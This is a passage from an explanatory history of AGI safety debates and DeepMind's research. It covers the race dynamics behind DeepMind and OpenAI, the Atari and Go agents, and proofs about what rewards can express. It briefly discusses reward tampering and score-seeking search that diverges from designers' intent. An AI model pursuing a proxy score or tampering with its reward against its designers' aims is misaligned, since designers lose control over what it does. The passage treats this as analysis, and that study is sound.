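In a written interview in 2011, Legg put the chance of human-level AI, assuming no war or other disaster, at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind. When asked how likely badly done AI was to cause human extinction, he replied that it depended on the period. For extinction within a year of something like human-level AI, he said "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

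At the end of that year he made a prediction that was easier to check. He expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. In 2011 most of the field would have called his dates absurd. By the end of 2019 researchers had trained separate systems with versions of each of these abilities. DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could play games, caption images and control a robot arm, came fairly close in 2022. Missing by about three years is good for such a forecast, and it lends some support to the premise that AGI was feasible within decades.

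### The chicken and the egg

The interviewer also asked Legg whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to solve AGI. Legg called this "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". He said researchers didn't agree on what intelligence was or how to measure it, let alone on how a human-level AI would work. He thought they could usefully study some theoretical questions in advance, but that without a "concrete and grounded understanding of AGI" an abstract analysis would be very shaky.

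A reader of the interview pointed out in reply that gaining a concrete understanding of AGI is different from trying to build one. Researchers could study a whole class of designs, check that it was safe, and only then explore within it. This reply has some force, since theorists did identify certain problems from equations alone, including agents that tamper with their own reward. Other problems became clear only after trained systems had displayed them. The original argument's premise therefore holds for some safety problems, and it supports building experimental systems more strongly than it supports trying to build the most capable system in the world.

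Yudkowsky gave a better reason for safety researchers to work close to the people building AI. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy*, a transcript from October 2013, he says he never had much hope of approaching "a random AGI project" shortly before disaster and handing over results to make its AI safe. If he is right, safety work done at a distance may never be applied to the AI that poses the danger.

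The speed of the final stage also matters. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Ben Goertzel (2010), himself an AGI developer, summarised the institute's case that an advanced AGI without a provably friendly design would probably improve itself very fast, and would then probably end up with values that left no room for people. He thought the conclusion followed from the premises but didn't accept the premises. Legg took a middle position. He suspected that the human team who understood a human-level AI would scale it up to something well beyond human ability, and that the machine would improve itself only afterwards. He said nobody knew how fast that would go. If he was right about the order, the character of the team would matter a great deal, because its members would be making decisions at the most dangerous point.

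Suleyman spoke very differently, at least in public. In 2015 he called talk of runaway machines "preposterous" and described AI as a tool that people would control. He later changed his emphasis, and his book *The Coming Wave* (2023) is largely about how hard it will be to contain AI and synthetic biology. Still, the build-first argument was mainly Legg's, and the three founders never all shared it in the same form.

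### How much caution a lead can buy

In a 2009 blog post, before DeepMind existed, Legg criticised the Singularity Institute for "betting on one horse", a single provably correct design. He proposed a different kind of organisation, closer to a venture capital firm. It would back several promising AGI teams, drop those that made no progress and meanwhile develop general ideas about safety. When one team began to make serious progress, the organisation would focus on making that team's design as safe as possible.

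This plan leaves most of the safety work until late in development, so the leading team must notice when it is close to building general AI and be able to slow down. AGI researchers already thought that who built AGI might matter. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* describes a 2009 questionnaire about how likely they thought harm would be if the first AGI able to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military or a for-profit company.

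But a leader's good intentions may not be enough. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI is safe with probability *s* and is otherwise a disaster for everyone. Each team values building a safe AI itself at 1 and a rival building one at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind which team builds a safe AI, and if *e* is 1, it regards a rival's safe AI as no better than a disaster.

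Suppose that two teams can see each other's capability and that the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. That is worthwhile for the rival if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − e)*s*, the value to it of letting the leader win. The highest level of safety at which the leader still wins is therefore:

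s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.5. If enmity rises to 1, that level falls to 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. The leader can be completely careful only if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. Armstrong and his colleagues also found that adding teams or giving them better information about everyone's progress can increase the danger.

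The model is very simple, and real developers don't just pick a level of safety. But it shows that a careful leader depends on having a long lead and rivals who don't much mind losing. The size of the prize makes both less likely. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, testified in 2026 that whichever company developed AGI first would have "a very big advantage", ABC News reported. Someone who believes this has a reason to want whoever is ahead to be careful, but also a reason to stop anyone else from getting ahead.

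### The sale to Google and the ethics board

Training large neural networks is expensive, and DeepMind had almost no revenue. Google bought it in 2014 for a reported $600 million, according to IMD's *Inside the rebel mind of Google's AI pioneer* (2021). The founders tried to keep some control through the terms of the sale, and Google agreed to set up an ethics board and keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. In 2019, the journalist Hal Hodson reported in the *Economist*'s magazine *1843* that a signed agreement also gave the board ultimate control over any AGI DeepMind built.

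This was strong oversight on paper, but the board met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and according to Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk (2023), that was its only meeting. Larry Page of Google attended, along with Hassabis, the Google chairman Eric Schmidt and the investor Reid Hoffman. Musk's chief of staff told Isaacson that Musk came away thinking the board was worthless and that Google had no intention of accepting limits on its power. This is a hostile account, since Musk was running a rival laboratory within months. But Google never announced who sat on the board, and there is no public record of any decision it made.

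The choice of members was part of the problem, because people with the money and standing to challenge Google on AI could also start a competitor. Musk and Hoffman helped fund OpenAI that December, as did Thiel, an early backer of DeepMind.

### A rival founded on the same reasoning

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its founding mission, and the case made hundreds of private messages public. They show the build-first argument passing from one laboratory to the next. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was almost definitely no. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". Legg had made the same argument in 2008, but now the rival to beat was Google, whose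 main AGI project was Legg's own company.

In a June email, Altman proposed a laboratory where safety would be "a first-class requirement" and five people would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world. Musk answered "Agree on all". This exchange came before the ethics board met at SpaceX, so disappointment with that meeting can't have started OpenAI, although it may have strengthened Musk's resolve. Musk later gave a different explanation. Fortune (2026) reported that he testified in April 2026 that OpenAI's origins went back to Page calling him a "specieist", apparently because he put humans ahead of machines. The emails deserve more weight than the testimony because Altman and Musk wrote them at the time, when neither was trying to win a lawsuit.

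OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015. That morning Altman told Musk of a rumour that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the new staff. The next day OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each. At Musk's urging, the founders advertised a commitment of $1 billion, and Musk promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. He donated $38 million in total, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

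The messages also show how much OpenAI's founders feared DeepMind. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," Musk wrote in February 2016, in an email quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*. He thought the company had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two years later Shivon Zilis, an adviser to OpenAI who was close to Musk, told him that slowing Hassabis down was "the only non-negotiable net good action" she could see. Musk doubted that he could do so meaningfully. In December 2018, four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he put its chance of staying relevant beside DeepMind at 0% unless it changed dramatically.

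These exhibits are poor evidence about DeepMind itself because they record what its competitors believed. They do not show that Hassabis wanted to rule anything. They are good evidence about enmity as the race model uses the term, where a rival cuts corners because of what it expects to happen if the leader wins, whether or not that expectation is fair. DeepMind's founders had hoped that a careful company in the lead would make the race safer, but Musk and his colleagues saw DeepMind's lead as the reason to race.

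OpenAI's founders soon had the same quarrel among themselves. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, the laboratory's chief scientist, reminded Musk that they had set up OpenAI to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" of the kind Musk feared from Hassabis. He wrote that it would therefore be a bad idea to adopt a structure that let Musk become a dictator himself. Altman later testified that the co-founders felt no single person should control AGI, according to OPB. Musk left the board in 2018.

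OpenAI began as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, as DW recounts. Altman defended the change in court as the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). DeepMind's founders had sold to Google under similar financial pressure. OpenAI's nonprofit board did use its powers to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

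### Project Mario

DeepMind's founders still wanted independence from Google, and they negotiated with it for years over a new legal structure because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. One option resembled a nonprofit. In 2017 DeepMind's leaders told staff at a retreat in Scotland that the company planned to separate from Google, but it never did. Parmy Olson reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in May 2021 that Google had called off the talks, and that DeepMind had told its employees a few weeks earlier.

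The name Project Mario comes from Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, *The Infinity Machine* (2026). Mallaby spent over thirty hours interviewing Hassabis, according to a review on tianpan.co (2026). This access is valuable, but it means much of the private side of the story, such as what the founders wanted at each stage and how Hassabis pitched the company to Suleyman over a poker game, rests on the memories of people with reputations to protect. Olson's reporting independently supports the outline of long negotiations, a plan to separate and a refusal by Google.

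The founders had little to bargain with. Google owned the company and paid for its computers, and they had given up their strongest bargaining position in 2014 in return for promises that only Google could carry out. They could have resigned, but that would have left the laboratory to people who perhaps cared less about safety, which they should avoid according to the build-first argument. Google later merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, to form what Google DeepMind calls "a single, focused team". The outside control that the founders had considered necessary failed under an owner that didn't want it, though this doesn't show that DeepMind handled its research recklessly.

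### Whether the race would have happened anyway

Critics of the build-first argument say that safety-minded people started the race they feared. The emails support one part of this criticism, since fear of DeepMind was plainly among the main reasons for founding OpenAI. Funding decisions support another. After Founders Fund and Good Ventures, a foundation concerned with AI risk, put $15 million into an AGI start-up called Vicarious, the post *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race* estimated that if other investors copied them, ten years of similar projects might attract $450 million. A third of that would pay for about 1,500 person-years of basic research into making AI more capable, without strong incentives for safety. The post's guess about the mechanism was good, but its estimate of the sums was far too low.

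Legg had worried about something similar in 2011. He said that by the time mainstream researchers took the risks seriously, large companies or governments might "start to secretly panic" and set off an arms race, though he seems not to have considered that the panic might begin among DeepMind's own investors.

The usual reply is that others would have built AGI regardless, and there is good evidence for a version of this claim. Neural networks made a major advance in image recognition in 2012, and large technology companies were soon competing to hire the people responsible. According to PC Gamer, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the company followed DeepMind's work because deep neural networks promised breakthroughs in areas such as language translation. He also recalled that Google had many other efforts under way, including Google Brain. These companies had commercial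 reasons to develop the technology and didn't need fear to motivate them.

But this reply is not enough to justify building first. Even if someone was bound to build AGI eventually, a new competitor can bring the date forward, and Legg himself thought that solving safety would take longer than building the machine, which would make every year matter. It seems likely that the people most afraid of the technology made it come sooner, even if it would probably have come anyway. Nobody can say how many years, if any, DeepMind and OpenAI took off the timetable, or how much worse safety research would have been in a later, purely commercial race.

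### The founders' heirs in 2026

Hassabis told the *Guardian* in 2025 that he would have preferred to keep AI in the laboratory for longer and produce more scientific results like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. At Stanford in June 2026, he spoke of a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories and asked for "smart regulation" that could keep up with the technology (Stanford GSB, 2026). He still expected enormous benefits from AGI, but he was now asking governments to restrain the race rather than relying on his own lead to make AGI safe.

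A recent delay at Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 partly over safety concerns, tests whether a leading company can be cautious without falling behind. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

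So a leading AI company can delay a large training run, at least when it sets the length of the delay itself. The benefit to the world is less clear. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, and the delay doesn't bind anyone else.

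## One learning program for many games

DeepMind's founders had built their company on the belief that one program could learn many different tasks from reward. They couldn't use the measure of universal intelligence that Shane Legg had devised with Marcus Hutter to track their progress, because nobody can calculate it exactly. In 2012 a group based mainly at the University of Alberta proposed a cruder measure, the number of old video games a single program could learn to play.

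### A benchmark made of Atari games

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) described software that connects a learning program to the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977. The program receives the screen image and picks one of 18 joystick actions, and its reward is the change in the game's score. Every game has the same interface, so a program can move from a shooting game to a tennis game without anyone rewriting it.

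The console had more than 500 games, and Bellemare and colleagues thought them varied enough to support a claim of generality. Because other people had designed the games to challenge and amuse human players, there was less risk that researchers would unintentionally test their methods on problems that suited them. The console is very simple, with 128 bytes of working memory, so a modern computer can run its games at 100 times their normal speed.

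Joel Veness, one of the four researchers, had built the AIXI approximation MC-AIXI-CTW and had helped Legg test agents on randomly generated programs. The group considered such tests clean in theory but far less practical than a large set of existing games. The games are narrower in scope than the theory, since they are a sample of what people enjoyed around 1980 rather than of all computable environments. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of ability on unfamiliar kinds of task.

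Machine learning researchers normally test a program on data that it did not see in training. Bellemare and colleagues applied the same rule to whole games. They adjusted their methods on five games and then evaluated them on 50 others, drawn at random from 123 suitable titles. The agent still learned each of the 50 games by playing it, but its designers could not tailor it to them. By testing this way, the group found that one of its own methods, which identified objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the first five games but much worse on the other 50.

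The baseline learner was Sarsa with a linear formula in place of a table, tested with five sets of hand-designed features, such as which colours appear in which part of the screen. After 5,000 practice games, learning did better in 40 of the 55 games than trivial strategies such as playing randomly or repeating one action. In Tennis, the best of all these policies effectively avoided playing and so lost no points.

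Programs that could try out moves in a copy of the game before making them did much better, beating both the learners and the trivial strategies in 49 games. In Asterix, the best learner scored 987, while the best of these programs scored 290,700 but took about 15 seconds to choose each action. The learning methods of 2012 missed most of the reward available in these games.

### Inside the deep Q-network

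DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN, uses Q-learning with a many-layered neural network to estimate the values. The program first shrinks each picture to a grey square of 84 by 84 pixels. It then stacks the four most recent pictures, because a single image can't show which way a ball is moving. The first layers of the network slide small filters across the whole image, so once the network learns to detect a pattern in one corner, it can detect it in the others too.

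The network outputs an estimate of Q for each available action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and repeats it for four frames. At first it chooses every action at random, and the share of random actions falls to a tenth over the first million frames.

Training reduces the squared gap between an estimate and its target:

loss = [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ)]²

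Here θ (theta) stands for the network's current weights and θ⁻ for an older copy of them. The discount factor γ is 0.99. In the earlier Q-learning example, the estimate was 2.0 and the target 3.7, so the loss would be 1.7², or 2.89. The algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss, which also changes the estimates for other screens.

That side effect is harmful when the training data arrive in order. One second of play gives about 15 decisions on nearly identical screens, and training on them in sequence repeatedly pushes the weights in the same direction. DQN therefore uses experience replay, an idea Long-Ji Lin had applied to robots in 1993. DQN stores a million recent experiences, each made up of a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation, and trains on 32 randomly chosen ones at a time.

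Replay also weakens the feedback between an agent's behaviour and its data, because the memory still holds experience from older policies. But this means the agent has to learn off-policy, so DQN keeps all three parts of the deadly triad and relies on engineering to limit the instability they can cause.

DeepMind added the older copy of the weights in 2015 to keep the targets from shifting with every update. Without the copy, an update that raises the estimate for one situation often raises the target too, because it also raises the estimate for the next situation. DQN computes its targets from the copy and replaces the copy with the current weights only after a fixed number of updates.

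In Sutton and Barto's example with a single weight, w, a frozen copy slows the weight's runaway growth but can't prevent it. The two situations have values of w and 2w, and w starts at 10. The copy holds the target near 20, so w levels off near 20. When the program next refreshes the copy, the target jumps to about 40 and w starts rising again. Preventing the runaway growth requires updates from whatever follows the second situation, which a large and varied memory is likely to contain.

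DeepMind also changed the reward during training, counting every gain in score as 1 and every loss as −1, so that the same learning rate would suit games that award single points and games that award thousands. As a result, training treated small and large gains alike. DeepMind still judged DQN by the actual game score, but in most games the simplified rewards were close enough to it for the training to work.

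### From seven games to 49

Mnih and colleagues first tested DQN in 2013 on seven games, training it for 10 million frames on each. It beat all earlier methods on six. On Space Invaders, an evolutionary method with a hand-built object detector had a higher best single-game score, 1,720 points to DQN's 1,075. DQN used the same settings for every game, except that in Space Invaders it chose an action every three frames instead of every four, because the lasers blinked and were invisible at the four-frame interval.

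It also outscored an expert human player on three games. The last column of the table uses a formula that DeepMind adopted in 2015, in which random play counts as 0% and the human score as 100%:

100 × (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

| Game | Random play | DQN, 2013 | Human expert | DQN relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
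| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

The average across these games would be well above 100% despite the failures, because the Breakout score is so high. DQN did best in games that reward quick reactions and worst in those that require longer-term strategy.

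In 2015 Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues extended the test to 49 games in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. They chose the settings through an informal search on five games and kept them the same for the other 44, much as the Alberta group had recommended. DQN beat the best earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43 games. It scored above 75% on the formula, the paper's threshold for human level, on 29 games. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, it learned to dig a tunnel at one side and send the ball behind the wall.

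They also tested every combination of replay and the older copy of the weights switched on or off, and performance was worse without them. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, describe the loss from removing replay as severe.

"Human level" here meant the level of one professional games tester after about two hours' practice on each game, with the sound off. DQN trained on each game for the equivalent of 38 days, over 400 times as long. The human benchmark also depends on who plays. In Seaquest, the Alberta group's beginner averaged 156 points, a score the linear learners of 2012 beat, while DeepMind's expert in 2013 scored 28,010.

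Five years later, some of the Alberta researchers returned to the benchmark with new colleagues. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) pointed out that the original software contained no randomness, so a program could get a high score by memorising a sequence of joystick movements without learning to respond to the screen. DQN's original results also came from a single training run per game.

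Researchers ran DQN five times on 60 games, using a new version of the software in which the console sometimes repeats the previous action instead of taking the new one. DQN scored lower than in earlier published results on only three games, so its success did not come simply from memorisation. However, Sarsa with a linear formula and a better set of hand-designed features did about as well overall, and each program was ahead on the same number of games. DQN learned its own features, so the Atari results are better evidence that a network can do without a human feature designer than that it will outperform one.

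### Three meanings of "general"

DQN was general in that one algorithm, with one set of settings, could learn many games. Mnih and colleagues trained a new network for each of the 49 games, so the network that plays Breakout can't play Pong. Legg and Hutter's formula also measures this kind of generality, since the agent starts in each environment without experience of the others.

Training a single network to do many tasks is harder, because learning one game can overwrite what the network learned from another. Google DeepMind (2016) reported that it could train one network on multiple Atari games. Machado and colleagues found that such attempts covered about a dozen games at most, that the games tended to be alike, and that researchers generally had to train an expert network first.

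Transfer means that learning one task helps an agent with a task it has never met. People rely on it constantly. Kumaran and Hassabis note that someone playing Breakout for the first time already knows how a ball bounces off a wall. Space Invaders and Demon Attack both put a spaceship at the bottom of the screen and enemies above it, so practice at one should help with the other. But a new DQN network starts from random weights and has to learn about spaceships from scratch. Experience of one task can even make an agent worse at another. Machado and colleagues still listed transfer as an open problem in 2017.

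These distinctions affect how worrying a result should be. An agent that transfers what it knows to new tasks may acquire a skill that nobody set out to train, and its designers will have a harder time listing its abilities in advance. An agent that needs a reward signal and weeks of practice for every new task can't easily do this. DQN's achievement was the least worrying of these, although press coverage of "human-level" play could easily suggest otherwise.

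### Montezuma's Revenge

The Alberta group had identified Montezuma's Revenge in 2012 as a game that seemed to need planning far beyond their methods. The player explores a pyramid full of traps. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the first reward comes only after the player has climbed down a ladder, jumped to a pole and then to a platform, climbed down another ladder, dodged an enemy, climbed a third ladder and picked up a key. DQN scored 0. *Deep Learning for Video Game Playing* (2017) reports that Gorila, a much larger distributed version, averaged 4.2, so it almost never reached the key.

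Q-learning spreads the value of a reward backwards from where the agent found it, so this process can't start until the agent finds a reward. Random actions are a poor way to find one. If ten choices in a row had to be exactly right, with 18 actions available each time, random play would succeed about once in 3.6 trillion attempts. The real game allows some leeway in timing, but it requires far more than ten choices.

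One remedy is to reward the agent for seeing something new. A program that keeps a table of situations can count its visits to each one, but an Atari agent hardly ever sees exactly the same screen twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with an estimate. They trained a model to give each screen a probability, then checked how much that probability rose after they trained it on that screen once more. If it rises from 1 in 100 to 2 in 101, the screen is about as familiar as one that has turned up once in 100 observations. If the probability rises only slightly relative to its starting value, the screen is already familiar.

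The agent then received a bonus on top of the game's score:

bonus = 0.05 / √(estimated count + 0.01)

A new screen earns a bonus of 0.5, and one with an estimated count of 100 earns about 0.005. After 50 million frames, an agent with the bonus regularly got through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, while the same agent without it had explored only two. One run reached 6,600 points. The researchers had solved much of the problem by rewarding the agent for finding new screens as well as for scoring points. The bonus had to shrink as screens became familiar, because otherwise it would have kept competing with the game's own points.

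### Agent57 and the last games to fall

By 2019 the best agents had very high average scores but still failed completely at a few games. DeepMind's MuZero, which plans with a learned model of the game, beat the human benchmark on 51 of 57 games. It scored more than 270 times the human level on Beam Rider but did no better than random play on Venture.

Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, judged agents by a measure that caps each game's score at 100%, so that very high scores on one game cannot make up for failure on another. MuZero scored 89.9% on this measure. Their own agent, Agent57, was the first to beat the benchmark on all 57 games, so it scored 100%. Its uncapped average was lower than MuZero's.

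Agent57 learns 32 policies at once, each with its own weight for novelty and a discount factor between 0.99 and 0.9999. A separate controller chooses a policy at the start of each game and learns from the final scores which policies are working. In several games, it began with policies that sought novelty and favoured near-term rewards, then moved to policies that gave more weight to later rewards and concentrated on the score.

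Separate networks estimate the value of points and the value of novelty. A small experiment with an empty room and one coin, where picking up the coin ends the episode, shows the reason most clearly. An agent rewarded for points should go straight to the coin, while one rewarded for novelty should avoid it and wander. A single network had trouble representing both values as the novelty bonus grew, but two networks worked well.

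Skiing was the last game on which Agent57 beat the human score. The player gets no reward until the end of the run, when each missed gate adds five seconds to the time. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away is multiplied by about 0.00004, so a missed gate near the start has almost no effect on what the agent learns. With a factor of 0.9999, the reward is multiplied by about 0.9. An earlier agent that used the higher factor had also beaten the human score at Skiing, but was unstable on other games as a result. Agent57 could choose a different discount factor for each game.

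Agent57 passed the benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but Skiing took 78 billion, which is about 41 years of play at 60 frames a second. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports scores for MEME, a successor designed to learn from fewer frames. On the game Alien, MEME scored about 41,000 points after 200 million frames, whereas Agent57 scored about 3,100 after a billion. Agent57 reached about 253,000 after 90 billion frames.

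Agent57 fixed DQN's most obvious shortcoming, but its generality was limited in the same way because it learned each game separately. By 2020 researchers had also studied these games for most of a decade and designed methods specifically for the hard ones, so it no longer meant much to describe 50 of them as unseen.

### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines. A position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can search all the possibilities. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) explains how AlphaGo used neural networks to select which moves to examine and to estimate how good the resulting positions were.

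DeepMind first trained a policy network to imitate people, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. The network predicted the expert's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing, until it beat the original in more than 80% of games.

DeepMind used the improved player's games to train a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result, so a network trained on complete games memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions. DeepMind solved this by training on 30 million positions, each from a different game. Replay in DQN addresses the same problem of correlated data.

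During play, AlphaGo builds a tree of possible continuations. At each position in the tree, it follows the move with the highest sum of Q, the average evaluation of the positions it has reached through that move, and a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N). P is the probability that the imitation network gives the move, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. When the search reaches a new position, it evaluates it by combining the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

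In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in Seoul. The most famous moment was move 37 of the second game. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* gives the chance of its being played as 1 in 10,000. According to a commentary on Google Arts & Culture, this was AlphaGo's estimate of the chance that a player would choose it.

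The formula for the bonus shows how a search can arrive at such a move. Suppose the imitation network gives a conventional move a probability of one half. After 5,000 tries, its bonus has shrunk to 0.5 / 5,001, about the same as for an untried move with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the two moves are otherwise equal, the search now tries the unusual one, and keeps returning to it if its evaluations are high. AlphaGo therefore looks first at the moves people usually play, but with enough evidence it can choose a different one. People can play such moves too. Move 78, which helped Lee win the fourth game, had a probability also estimated at 1 in 10,000.

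AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in December 2017, learned chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go without human games. It started from the rules and played against itself, using one network to produce both move probabilities and position evaluations. It beat Stockfish, the leading chess program. DeepMind used the same algorithm for all three games but trained a separate network for each, as it had with DQN. AlphaZero also needed a perfect simulator of each game to search ahead, which is easy to provide for chess but impossible for most real-world situations.

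### What the surprise changed

Silver and colleagues wrote that experts had thought a computer victory over a Go professional was "at least a decade away". DeepMind had an interest in making its achievement look as large as possible, but Plaat, a computer scientist who has long worked on game-playing programs, gives the same account. He recalls that computer Go had been stuck around strong amateur level for years and that specialists expected to wait at least ten more years for grandmaster play.

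An error of that size matters for safety because some plans, including the one Legg proposed in 2009, depend on people noticing when AGI is close. Go is only one game, and the field's forecasts may have been poor partly because few people had yet applied large neural networks and Google's computers to it. A similar sudden investment could make forecasts about AGI wrong too.

Move 37 was a different sort of surprise, because AlphaGo's designers knew the program's precise objective and still could not have predicted the move. This was harmless in Go, where the rules limit what a player can do and a win was exactly what the designers wanted. An equally inventive search for a high score is riskier when the score only roughly measures what the designers want.

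It is harder to show that the match changed anyone's mind about risk. Lee said he had thought AlphaGo was "merely a machine" until he saw the move and decided it was creative, but this was a new view of its ability, not its danger. Plaat remembers that organisers everywhere invited AI researchers to give lectures, and that audiences asked what the wins would mean "for the future of the human race". His account is good evidence that AlphaGo brought the question to a wider public, but not that the lectures left audiences more worried.

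Much of the alarm among insiders came before *Nature* published the AlphaGo paper on 28 January 2016 and before the match in Seoul. Fear of DeepMind had already helped to bring about OpenAI by then. Musk wrote in an email the month after the paper appeared that DeepMind was causing him stress. The two may be connected, but the reason he gave was the company's philosophy.

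## Whether learning from reward is enough for general intelligence

AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi and Go with no goal except winning. In 2021 David Silver, who had led its development, joined Richard Sutton and two other DeepMind researchers in proposing that reward might be enough to produce every kind of intelligence. They suggested that an agent maximising a reward in a rich enough world would learn perception, language, social skills and the other abilities that people associate with intelligence. Sutton's older reward hypothesis concerns which goals designers can specify, rather than what an agent would learn. It holds that any goal or purpose can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward.

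Either claim could be true without the other. An agent might become generally intelligent by pursuing one simple reward even if some other goals could not be expressed as rewards. And every goal might be expressible as a reward, yet learning from that reward could be too slow to be practical.

### A goal with no matching reward

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examined the reward hypothesis by imagining a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through rewards alone. They considered Markov rewards, the standard kind, which depend only on the current situation and action. They proved that there are some tasks these rewards cannot express.

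One of their examples has only two situations and two actions. Picture a robot that goes back and forth between two rooms. Each room has a red button and a blue button, and pressing either one sends the robot to the other room. Alice wants it to press a different colour in each room, and she doesn't mind which goes where. Call the rewards for red and blue R₁ and B₁ in the first room, and R₂ and B₂ in the second. A round trip earns:

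- red, then blue (acceptable): R₁ + B₂
- blue, then red (acceptable): B₁ + R₂
- red both times (unacceptable): R₁ + R₂
- blue both times (unacceptable): B₁ + B₂

The two acceptable totals add up to R₁ + B₁ + R₂ + B₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so Alice can't pick numbers that make both acceptable policies earn more than both unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't help, since it only shrinks the rewards from the second room. The instruction "always move in the same direction" on a grid fails for a similar reason if every direction is equally acceptable.

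Such failures are fairly common. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four situations and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the sets had no matching reward. They also devised an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. However, a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. Alice therefore needs to know which environments Bob will operate in, which is difficult if she is designing a general-purpose agent.

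The robot's task is easy to express if the reward can depend on memory. Alice can add the last colour pressed to the description of the situation and give a reward of 1 for each change of colour. So the theorem applies only to rewards that don't depend on the past, and it remains open whether a numerical reward can express any goal when it may depend on everything that has happened.

### Five conditions on a goal

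Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are records of everything the agent observed and did, and between gambles over histories. A Markov reward can express the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

- **Completeness.** Given any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
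- **Transitivity.** Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Independence.** Anyone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate.
- **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Adding the same first step to two futures multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, that depends only on that step.

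The first four come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. They guarantee a utility, a number that ranks histories and gambles. A designer could then reward each step by the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far, but calculating that might require remembering everything. The fifth condition removes the need for memory. If t is a step and h is the history that follows it, the utility u satisfies:

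u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

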